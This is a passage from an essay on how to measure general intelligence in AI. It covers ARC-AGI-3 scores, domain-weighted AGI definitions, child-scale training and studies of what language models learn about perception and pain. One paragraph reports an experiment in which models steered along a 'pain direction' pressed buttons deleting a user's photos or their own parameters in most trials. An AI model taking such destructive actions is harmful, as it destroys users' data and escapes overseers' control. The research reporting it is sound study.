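Priors are whatever the system already has that helps with a task, and experience is what it encounters while learning the task. Difficulty measures how far the task departs from that experience. Suppose two people become equally good at a card game, one after 10 hands and the other after 10,000. The first learned far more efficiently. Legg and Hutter's measure would also give the first player a higher score, because that player starts winning sooner, but it doesn't raise a player's score for starting with less knowledge.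 Chollet's exact definition, like theirs, depends on the lengths of the shortest possible programs, so nobody can calculate it precisely.

Joscha Bach wants even more efficiency. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have "read far less than us" and would also be more compact than people. That is a reasonable description of an ideal learner, but it can't be the threshold for human-level intelligence because no human meets it. Today's models are nowhere near it, since a large training corpus contains tens of thousands of times as many words as a well-read 20-year-old has encountered.

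The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, further argues that models reason well only in fields where they already have plenty of knowledge and where their answers can be checked exactly. Human reasoning, it argues, doesn't depend on knowledge of the field. The claim about models fits their most spectacular results, which have come in mathematics, where computers can check proofs.

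It is an exaggeration to say that people reason equally well about any subject. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which of four cards they had to turn over to find out whether a rule had been broken. Nearly three quarters answered correctly when the rule was about the legal drinking age. Almost none did when it was about letters and numbers, although the logic was the same. Like models, people reason better about familiar things, so the difference between them is one of degree.

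### Scores in ten domains

Hendrycks and colleagues treat general knowledge as one of ten equally weighted domains, so a model that knew everything a well-educated adult knows would get only 10% of the total score for it. The table shows the scores they gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), out of 10 percentage points in each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
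| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 earned two thirds of its points from knowledge, literacy and mathematics, and GPT-5 earned about half of its points from them. GPT-5 did worst in memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling the name of someone the user introduced yesterday or applying a formatting rule agreed earlier in the week. Both models had little or no ability to do this.

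The definition leaves out physical abilities, so touch earns no points and movement is tested only through tasks on a screen, such as choosing the path a zip should follow round a suitcase or moving a virtual mouse. GPT-5 therefore lost none of the 43 points for being unable to touch or physically move things.

The equal weights are a choice that the test results don't require. Speed counts as much as reasoning, for example, and a few points for speed can hide a serious weakness elsewhere.

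Newer models don't seem to have official scores. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues run for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some of the gaps have probably narrowed since then. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes in Codex, the company's coding tool, when its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) fills up. It can also search earlier windows for details missing from the notes.

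With such a system, Astra could probably recall a formatting rule from Monday. Whether that should earn points for memory depends on whether the test covers the model alone or the model with its software. Similarly, consulting a diary would be cheating in a memory test but acceptable at work.

### How much one weakness should count

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets a strength in one domain make up for total failure in another. Human abilities depend on each other, as when reasoning relies on working memory, so Fourati wants a score that falls sharply when any domain is very weak. It uses a family of averages,

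$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where s<sub>i</sub> is the score in domain i, from 0 to 1. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more, and at p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. The final score is the average of M<sub>p</sub> over all values of p from −1 to 1. Because a single zero would make M<sub>p</sub> zero whenever p is zero or less, Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth.

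GPT-5 scores 58% at p = 1 (one point more than in the current version of the original paper), 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0, and almost 0% at p = −0.5. Its final score is 24%. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%.

Most of GPT-5's drop comes from the zero for memory storage. If that score rose to 30% and nothing else changed, GPT-5 would get about 55% on the same formula. The method also can't be right as a measure of general intelligence, because it gives some people far too low a score. A blind person with full marks in the other nine domains would get 90% on the ordinary average but only about 38% on Fourati's measure, which is closer to GPT-5's score than to that of a sighted person with full marks.

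Fourati supports the lower figure by noting that it is closer to the roughly 10% and 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles. But percentages on different tests aren't on the same scale. Astra, for example, has since scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2, which doesn't mean it is 95% of the way to AGI.

Still, one missing ability can matter a great deal. Henry Molaison lost almost all ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953. Two years later his IQ was above average, yet he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. Molaison was clearly intelligent, but he could not have managed a week-long project at work. A zero for memory therefore weakens the claim that a model can do people's jobs much more than it weakens the claim that a model can think.

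### Games without instructions

Chollet designed his own tests to keep differences in knowledge from affecting the comparison. In the first ARC-AGI, from 2019, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models did badly on these puzzles for years, however much text they trained on, until developers taught them to reason at length before answering.

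The foundation suspects that later scores partly reflect practice on similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, though nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. A developer can also have a model invent millions of such puzzles and train on the solutions.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. It has 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and require only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. Players have to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, and then apply what they have learned in harder levels.

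The score depends on the number of actions. If a human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, it gets

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with an upper limit slightly above 1. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count more. Thinking costs nothing, so the score measures how much experience of the game the model needs and ignores how much computing it does.

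When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. By the summer, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, Astra scored 62.7% in the common setup and 99.9% in a setup that uses OpenAI's own features. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% in the same two setups, respectively, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 then had the best score in the common setup, 81.2%.

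The two setups differ in what a model can remember, which greatly affected Astra's score. In the common setup, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from move to move, and the software condenses older material when the record gets too long. Even with reasoning effort at the lowest setting, "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second setup, compared with 35.2% in the common one.

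OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made this complaint in July. At the time, the standard software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, and eventually its oldest moves too. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the common setup, which also lets it compare companies' models on equal terms. But people remember their own thoughts between moves and would surely do worse if they had to rely entirely on notes, so the setup with OpenAI's features seems to allow a fairer comparison with people. The features are also general ones that OpenAI uses in its products, unlike software designed for particular games. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed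 at 0% on another.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They attended 90-minute sessions and had one attempt at each game, with no more information than the models get. About ten people tried each game. ARC Prize set the standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. It had originally used the second-best player's number, but found that one lucky early choice could then determine the standard.

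Each level's baseline excludes people who failed it, so "human level" is a more demanding standard than it sounds. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Two of 14 people finished bp35, while everyone who played r11l finished it.

OpenAI estimates from the public records that the average tester would score 48%. Astra's lower result, 62.7%, is still above that and comes from private games that ARC Prize designed to be harder. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games, and acknowledges that they didn't.

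Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas a human attempt cost about $13 before bonuses. This difference is relevant to Bach's complaint to Musser about the computing power that models need, but not to Chollet's measure, which is about experience.

A more serious doubt is whether models practised on similar games. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a separate, private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on the genre, though they can't show what Anthropic used.

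Astra might have had similar practice. Chollet's 2019 formula includes that practice in the denominator, along with any other relevant training, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions in the game itself. The benchmark therefore can't show that Astra has learned efficiently over its whole history. It does show that Astra can use what it has to quickly learn a game it hasn't seen, which takes a good deal more than looking up stored answers.

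Success on puzzles doesn't imply general intelligence either. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5, which has far more knowledge, had scored lower a year earlier. The small model's result is evidence that these puzzles don't require much knowledge, but the model lacks the knowledge for other tasks, such as giving legal advice. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether models can create new ideas.

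### Learning from as little as a child

The BabyLM contest addresses a separate question, whether a neural network needs so much text. Since 2023, competitors have trained language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter by early adolescence. A smaller category has a limit of 10 million. Much of the text is transcribed speech and writing for children.

The organisers, Alex Warstadt and colleagues, reported that the first year's winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar, such as choosing the correct sentence from a pair, and fairly basic language understanding. So a network can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. That weakens the argument that neural networks are hopelessly inefficient, but nobody has trained a model with anything like Astra's range of abilities on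 only 100 million words.

The contest also shows that results depend on computing power, not just data. In the second year, entries that used more computing generally did better, partly because a model can go over the same text again and again. None of that year's entries in the category for text and images beat the organisers' own baseline models, so the contest didn't show that learning from pictures can make up for a shortage of words.

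Other researchers have used recordings of what children see and hear. For a collection called SAYCam, three babies wore head cameras for a few hours a week. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong et al., 2024) describes a network trained on 61 hours of video from one of the babies, recorded when the child was 6 to 25 months old. The network started with no knowledge of words or objects and learned to connect video frames with transcripts of what people were saying at the time.

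Vong and colleagues then gave the network a word, such as "ball", and four pictures from the child's recordings. It picked the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored about 67%. The network's result is impressive because the 61 hours of recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking life over that period. But the main test covered just 22 categories, and the network did much worse with pictures of objects that looked different from the ones in the child's home.

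*The BabyView dataset* (Long et al., 2024) reports that models improved with more hours of head-camera video but still did worse than models trained on carefully selected data, especially at vision. A network trained this way may learn less than the child who wore the camera because it can't choose what to look at or touch, or because its learning method is worse.

### Whether a slow learner can catch up

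Chen and colleagues respond to the argument about efficiency by saying that a slow learner can end up with the same mastery as a fast one. This is true of many skills. If one person took two years to learn Latin and another took ten, a reader might not be able to tell from their translations which was which. Someone who asks what a model can do now, as Chen and colleagues do, has no reason to count the amount of training text against it.

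The reply works less well for skills that nobody could have learned in advance. A new employee has to find out how the office does things, which clients are difficult, and what the manager means by "urgent". These things may change every few months, so a learner who needs years to master them will master them too late. Learning efficiently is therefore part of doing the job well, and even a definition based only on performance has to take it into account.

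Language models learn slowly through changes to their parameters. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on invented biographies needed to see a fact about 1,000 times to store it efficiently, whereas an employee usually needs to hear only once that a client pays late. But a model can use a fact as soon as it appears in the prompt, and results on ARC-AGI-3 show that Astra can learn the rules of a new game this way. Chen and colleagues could therefore say that current models aren't slow learners in the ways that matter.

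Whether this is good enough for a job depends on how well the model keeps and organises what it learns. Agüera y Arcas thinks a longer prompt is a poor substitute for memory because old instructions pile up. Models are getting better at finding information in long prompts. On an OpenAI test of finding the right passage among similar ones in texts of up to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. But noticing that an instruction no longer applies is harder than finding it, and some skills are hard to put into notes. An experienced editor, for example, often knows that a paragraph is wrong before being able to explain why.

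ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether a model keeps learning over months, because people usually finish or give up on one of its games within 20 minutes. A better test would keep the same model in one job for six months, alongside new human employees, and compare how much each improved. If the model's work was no better in the sixth month than in the first, its memory would still be a serious limitation, however much knowledge it started with.

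### Whether any intelligence is general

Some people reject the question of whether models have general intelligence because they think nothing has it. In December 2025, LeCun said the concept made no sense because human intelligence is highly specialised. People are good at what evolution and ordinary life require, and don't notice the problems they can't conceive of.

He supported this with an argument about numbers. Suppose each of the million fibres in an optic nerve is either on or off. There are then 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible patterns, and a rule that answers yes or no for every pattern is one of

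$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

possible rules. A brain with 10<sup>14</sup> connections that each hold one bit has at most 2<sup>10<sup>14</sup></sup> settings. That is a huge number, but a negligible fraction of the number of rules, so a brain could never learn more than a tiny part of what is possible in principle.

The arithmetic is correct, but almost all of those rules are arbitrary lists of answers with no pattern to discover, so being unable to learn them is hardly a defect. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A person can learn chess, plumbing, Portuguese and tax law, which is what most people mean by general intelligence. Chollet similarly accepts in his 2019 paper that human intelligence is specialised, but still calls it general within the range of tasks that people face.

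LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and that he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". His objection is reasonable, because "general" suggests that people can do anything. But changing the word wouldn't settle the question about language models. Someone would still have to decide which human abilities count, and whether a model has reached human level if it can answer tax law questions on its first day but may not improve by its hundredth.

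## What text teaches about perception and bodily feeling

LeCun's better argument against relying on text is that people rarely write down what everyone knows from experience, such as how firmly to hold a wet glass. Researchers test how much of this knowledge gets into text anyway by asking language models about colours, smells, movements and pain, and comparing the answers with people's.

### Ratings of thousands of words

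*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used 4,442 English words that people had already rated in two large surveys. In one survey, people rated general features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easy it is to picture. In the other, they rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including interoception, and by moving five parts of the body. For "flower", for example, they rated how much they experience a flower by smelling it and by moving their torso.

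The researchers gave the same instructions to four models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. Because people's ratings also differ, they compared how well each model agreed with individual raters to how well the raters agreed with each other. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

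| Model | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, text only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM, text only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4, text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini, text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models fell short on every sense and every kind of movement. Gemini did too, which suggests that pictures aren't enough by themselves. GPT-4 did as well as a human rater on sight, touch, taste and interoception, but not on hearing or smell.

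Xu and colleagues also compared whole patterns of similarity, such as whether a model's sensory ratings put "pasta" closer to "noodles" than to "roses". OpenAI's models matched people's sensory patterns almost as closely as their general ones, but matched their movement patterns much less closely. Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and movement, so the finding that movement is the weakest area comes mainly from OpenAI's models. One explanation the researchers offer is that people describe movements less often.

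Xu, Peng and colleagues think learning from images helped GPT-4 and Gemini rate words more like people do. An early version of their study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives correlations with the average human rating, where 1 means that the model ranked the words in the same order as people. For sight, the correlation rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. For foot and leg movements, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.58. In the published study, how closely a feature was related to sight explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

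This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its access to pictures. It also caught up with human raters on taste, even though people's ratings for taste have almost no correlation with their ratings for sight. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) later tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that can also take in images. Its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, no better than random numbers.

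### Colours, tones and maps

Colour was an obvious place to look for traces of perception in language models because psychologists have measured how similar colours look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) took 330 colour samples that 51 people had named. They then checked whether words for similar colours, such as "violet" and "purple", also had similar embeddings in three text-only models, including Google's BERT.

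They did, to a modest extent. The researchers also fitted a simple formula that used the embeddings of a colour's names to predict its position in the space of human colour perception. After they subtracted what the same method achieved with shuffled colours, the formula explained about three quarters of the variation. But a formula that used only counts of which words appear near each colour word explained 70% to 72%. Simple patterns of word use therefore contain much of the structure of colour, and a model doesn't need to be very sophisticated to pick it up.

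In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar two colours, tones or tastes are, from 0 to 1. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The best correlations with people's judgments were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for spoken consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin. The score for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.46 with each other.

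The three highest scores are for qualities that people measure with numbers. The models received colours, for instance, as codes that specify amounts of red, green and blue, so they could judge how similar two colours were partly by comparing the codes. Comparing numbers can't fully explain the scores, because the models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as people do, although the notes' frequencies are far apart. A model could have learned about octaves from books on music theory.

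GPT-4 also named colours differently in Russian and English. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue and light blue, and GPT-4 used both when the researchers asked in Russian about the same colour codes. It put the boundary between them in a slightly different place than Russian speakers did, choosing the word for dark blue for 18 samples where they chose it for 29.

Unlike Xu and colleagues, Marjieh and colleagues found no sign that training on images had helped, since GPT-4 improved on the earlier models about as much for pitch, taste and consonants as for colour. Neither team could compare two models that differed only in whether they had been trained on images, so the disagreement is unresolved.

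In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a few examples could connect a model's words to something outside ordinary text. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), they gave a GPT model 60 colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. The scoring was strict, since "wine" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red".

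Coelho Mollo and Millière report that in a similar test with directions on a grid, the largest model, GPT-3, could apply direction words to new grids after seeing a few examples, even when the researchers had rotated the grid. Smaller models couldn't. This bears on the worry that someone could swap the meanings of "left" and "right" and still accept all the same sentences. Text may not settle which word means which direction, but a few examples can if the model has already learned how directions relate to each other.

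In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of places, recorded the models' internal activity, and fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to predict each place's latitude and longitude from that activity. They used the same method to predict dates. The predictions were accurate enough for them to conclude that the models had learned something like a map and a timeline from text alone.

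A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model can use it. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were poor at connecting words such as "close" with numbers, even when the prompt included the coordinates, distances and bearings. The best model, Qwen3-8B, got 66.7% right on three-choice questions about distance. But Qwen3-8B is a small model, and its mistakes may reflect how it handles numbers more than what text can teach.

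### Knowledge that models don't use unprompted

Newer models have learned more about experience than their answers usually reflect. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, abstract words such as "justice" and asked for any properties, situations or associations. Another model then sorted the answers into categories such as emotions, sensations and movements, social situations, and related words.

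The models gave many more related words than people did and mentioned emotions and internal states much less. Across 293 words, no model's mix of categories correlated with people's above about 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better. A second experiment, with 236 words and different categories, gave similar results.

Chlapanis and colleagues also asked the same models directly how strongly 751 nouns related to things like colour, taste, emotion and movement. The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models also did better on this task. The researchers conclude that models have learned much of what people associate with a concept but don't use it in the same way when they answer freely.

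The human ceiling in the first experiment makes the difference between models and people look somewhat too large. It compares averages for groups of people, which smooth out individual quirks, but ten answers from one model are more like the answers of one person with fixed habits than those of a group. Still, models from different companies resembled each other much more than they resembled people, so the difference isn't just one model's habit. It may reflect training rather than a lack of knowledge, because developers train models to give clear, impersonal answers. Someone who writes dictionary entries all day might also say "fairness" before mentioning the anger of being cheated.

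Wu and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that models already contain some of this knowledge but don't use it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and movement ratings for 2,358 English words, then tested it on other words. The match between its pattern of similarities and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model also got better at rating movement.

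A few thousand numbers can't contain everything about seeing and moving, so the model probably learned in training to use information it already had. But that skill was narrow, since the model's ratings hardly improved when the researchers presented the human judgments as questions and answers rather than ratings. The model may have learned more about how people fill in this questionnaire than about what the experiences are like.

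### Smell and touch

Smell is a harder test than colour, because people describe smells less often and English has few words for them. Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,010 questions about smells for *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.4% overall. It was right 92% of the time when judging whether a substance has any smell, and 78% of the time when choosing the main description of a smell from four options.

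It was barely better than guessing at judging how similar two mixtures smell, with 26% correct on a four-point scale where guessing would give 25%. Models can't smell the mixtures, as most people could, and they tended to assume that mixtures smell alike if they share many molecules. When similar-smelling mixtures shared many molecules, the models were right about 85% of the time, but when such mixtures shared few, they were almost never right.

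Makri and colleagues also asked each question in two ways, once with the substance's name and once with a code for its molecular structure. Every model did better with names, by 7 percentage points on average, which suggests that models rely mostly on what people have written about a substance. The difference was 19 points for Llama 3.3 but only 2.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. The strongest models may work out some smells from the structure, or they may be better at recognising which substance the code describes.

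The benchmark doesn't compare models with people who answered the same written questions. Most people can't tell from a molecule's name what it smells like, so a model could easily outscore them on the written questions and still know less about smells. The names help with facts that somebody has recorded, but not much with a new mixture, which a person could smell directly.

In a game described in *TouchAI* (2024), 40 people handled textiles and described them, and a language model guessed which textile each person was describing. The model did much better with some textiles than with others. Its internal representations grouped the materials by what people call them rather than by how they feel. The game used older models, and its result depends on how well the players could put a texture into words. The difficulty of describing texture also limits what a model can learn about touch from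 text.

### Beauty, pain and the body

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, compared people's and language models' reactions to 347 photographs. In an earlier study, more than 500 people had rated the photographs' beauty and reported their emotions and any sensations in seven parts of the body. Abe and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash similar questions.

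The models' answers, like people's, linked beauty with joy and admiration, and ugliness with disgust. Their beauty ratings were typically closer to an individual person's than another person's were. But people who found a picture beautiful tended to report a sensation in the upper abdomen, and most of the models showed no such link. Their answers instead indicated less sensation in the hands and feet for more beautiful pictures, a pattern absent in people.

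A model's statement that it feels something in its feet can't be a report of a sensation in the ordinary sense, so the experiment tests whether the model can predict what people would say. Books often describe joy at a sunset but rarely mention how it feels in the upper abdomen. The models tested were from mid-2025, and newer ones might predict the pattern better, especially now that the finding has been published.

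Pain is common in books too, and models have learned a good deal about it. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked inside 25 models whose parameters are public. They wrote 100 sentences about physical or emotional pain and 100 others about related things, such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. For each sentence s, they recorded the model's internal activity h<sub>s</sub>, which is a list of numbers. They then subtracted the average for the other sentences, C, from the average for the pain sentences, P:

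$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s \in P} h_s - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{s \in C} h_s$$

Removing some unrelated variation gave a "pain direction", and a model's activity points further along it when the model reads about pain. With naturally worded sentences, a randomly chosen pain sentence scored higher along it than a randomly chosen other sentence at least 93% of the time in every model. Sentences about injuries that didn't hurt scored lower than those about pain, so the direction doesn't simply detect injury. It was just as clear in models that had only been through the first stage of training, so predicting text was enough to produce it.

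The researchers also added the pain direction to a model's activity while it was running. After some extra training, larger Qwen models with this addition pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos or the model's own parameters in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% without it. An animal in pain usually tries to make it stop, but the models pressed the buttons even when doing so offered no relief. Tagliabue and colleagues think the direction disrupts a model's usual avoidance of harm more than it makes the model try to escape.

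*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) added the same kind of direction while models worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-32B didn't name pain in any of 2,880 trials. The smaller models almost never did, except in a few cases where their own altered answers revealed it. Yet a probe could distinguish pain from sadness in the models' internal activity with 98% to 100% accuracy. When models completed sentences beginning "I feel", the pain direction made them write words like "guilty" and "worthless", but never "hurt" or "ache".

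A person in severe pain would notice, so these results make it less likely that the models were feeling any. They don't rule it out, because a model may be unable to report some of its own states. With a little training, the smaller models learned to name the added state correctly every time, so a model's report of pain is also weak evidence that the model feels pain. The experiments do show that a model can learn from text, without ever having been hurt, to distinguish pain from fear, sadness and painless injury.

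### What people born blind know

People who lack a sense also have to learn about it from others. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked adults who had been blind from birth to order animals by size and height and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind participants mostly agreed with sighted people, except about colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* gives an example of the smaller disagreements. Both groups said elephants and rhinos are bigger than bears and cows, but only sighted people said bears are bigger than cows.

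Kim, Elli and Bedny concluded that blind people mainly work out what animals look like from the kind of animal and the way it lives, rather than remembering what sighted people tell them. Colour is the easiest part of an animal's appearance to put into words, yet the blind and sighted groups disagreed about it most. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that it is black.

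Differences also remain in how blind and sighted people use what they know. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that blind people listed fewer perceptual features for animals than sighted people did. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found the least agreement on how similar different birds are, and blind people tended to rate them as more alike. Even so, blind participants' brains had areas specialised for living things, as sighted people's do.

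This is good evidence that people can learn a lot about appearance through conversation and inference. Language models can probably do the same, and they have an advantage on colour. Someone may go years without hearing what colour a particular animal is, while that information might appear thousands of times in a training corpus. But blind people can also reason from touch and hearing, which a text-only model lacks.

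### The object on the pushed table

In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun said that even a vastly more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn some things from text, such as the fact that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed this was too obvious for anyone to write down.

Later chatbots answered the question easily, including early versions of ChatGPT that had learned only from text. LeCun may well have been right that hardly anyone had explained this in writing, but people do write about waiters carrying drinks on trays, passengers asleep on trains and coffee cups left on the roofs of cars. A model that has to predict what happens next in such stories can learn that things usually move with whatever they are resting on. Blind people seem to make the same kind of inference about animals.

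The answer to this question soon became poor evidence, because the interview and discussions of it ended up online, where a model could learn the answer directly. Variations on the question are more informative. For example, if someone jerks the table hard, a heavy book may slide and a marble will probably roll off. Current models can explain this too, so LeCun's example no longer supports the claim that text leaves out basic physics. His wet glass is a better example.

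### Mary and the colour red

In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has read everything there is to know about the physics of light and how the brain processes colour. She knows that red looks more like orange than like green. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought she would learn something new, namely what it is like to see red.

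Jackson used the story to argue that a complete physical account of the world would leave something out. Many philosophers disagreed, and he later changed his mind. A common reply is that Mary doesn't learn a new fact but gains new abilities, such as recognising red at a glance and imagining it afterwards. Whoever is right, the story separates knowing how colours relate to each other from knowing what they look like. A model that does well on a test of colour may have the first kind of knowledge without the second. The experiments with colours, tones and word ratings all concern relations of this kind.

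Mary is intelligent before she leaves the room, so intelligence doesn't require knowing what red is like. But unlike a text-only model, she can see and has had many other experiences.

It also matters whether Mary lacks information or an experience. While she is in the room, she can't sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour. An ordinary sorting machine with a camera can, but few people think it knows what red is like. Some definitions of AGI depend only on what a system can do. Under those definitions, a missing experience counts against a model only if there is a task that no amount of sensor data would enable it to do, and nobody has clearly identified one.

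Pain may be the best example of a feeling for which knowledge is a poor substitute. Some people are born unable to feel pain because of a rare mutation. They usually have normal intelligence and can learn that fire burns, but they often injure themselves badly because nothing forces them to pull their hand away. An engineer could give a robot a damage signal that interrupts whatever it is doing, which might protect it as well as pain protects people. Whether the robot would be in pain is a question about consciousness, not intelligence, since people with the mutation can be intelligent without ever having felt pain.

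## How language models do on physical tasks

It is easier for a language model to explain why a wet glass slips than to carry one. Benjamin Spiegel, a PhD candidate in computer science at Brown University, argued in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that a true AGI must be able to solve problems such as repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food. Several definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks, and Spiegel considers those definitions incomplete.

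Spiegel also argues that many physical problems, such as sweeping a floor, can't be turned into problems of manipulating symbols. One model learned to track the pieces in the board game Othello from lists of moves, but he doesn't consider this a counterexample because Othello is already symbolic and can be played with pen and paper. The model also seems to have learned some rules that don't hold in every game, such as that square B4 is empty if it doesn't appear before A4 in the list of moves. He suspects that language models rely on similar rules about words. A model could learn to reject "The fridge is in the apple" from the nouns that usually appear on either side of "is in", without any grasp of how big fridges are.

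The pen-and-paper comparison proves less than it seems to, because a computer that sweeps a floor through a robot also manipulates symbols. It only receives numbers from a camera and sends numbers to motors, and its success depends on whether it has learned enough to send the right ones. Spiegel's stronger point is that developers found huge amounts of existing text and pictures but have no comparable supply of data on bodies in action.

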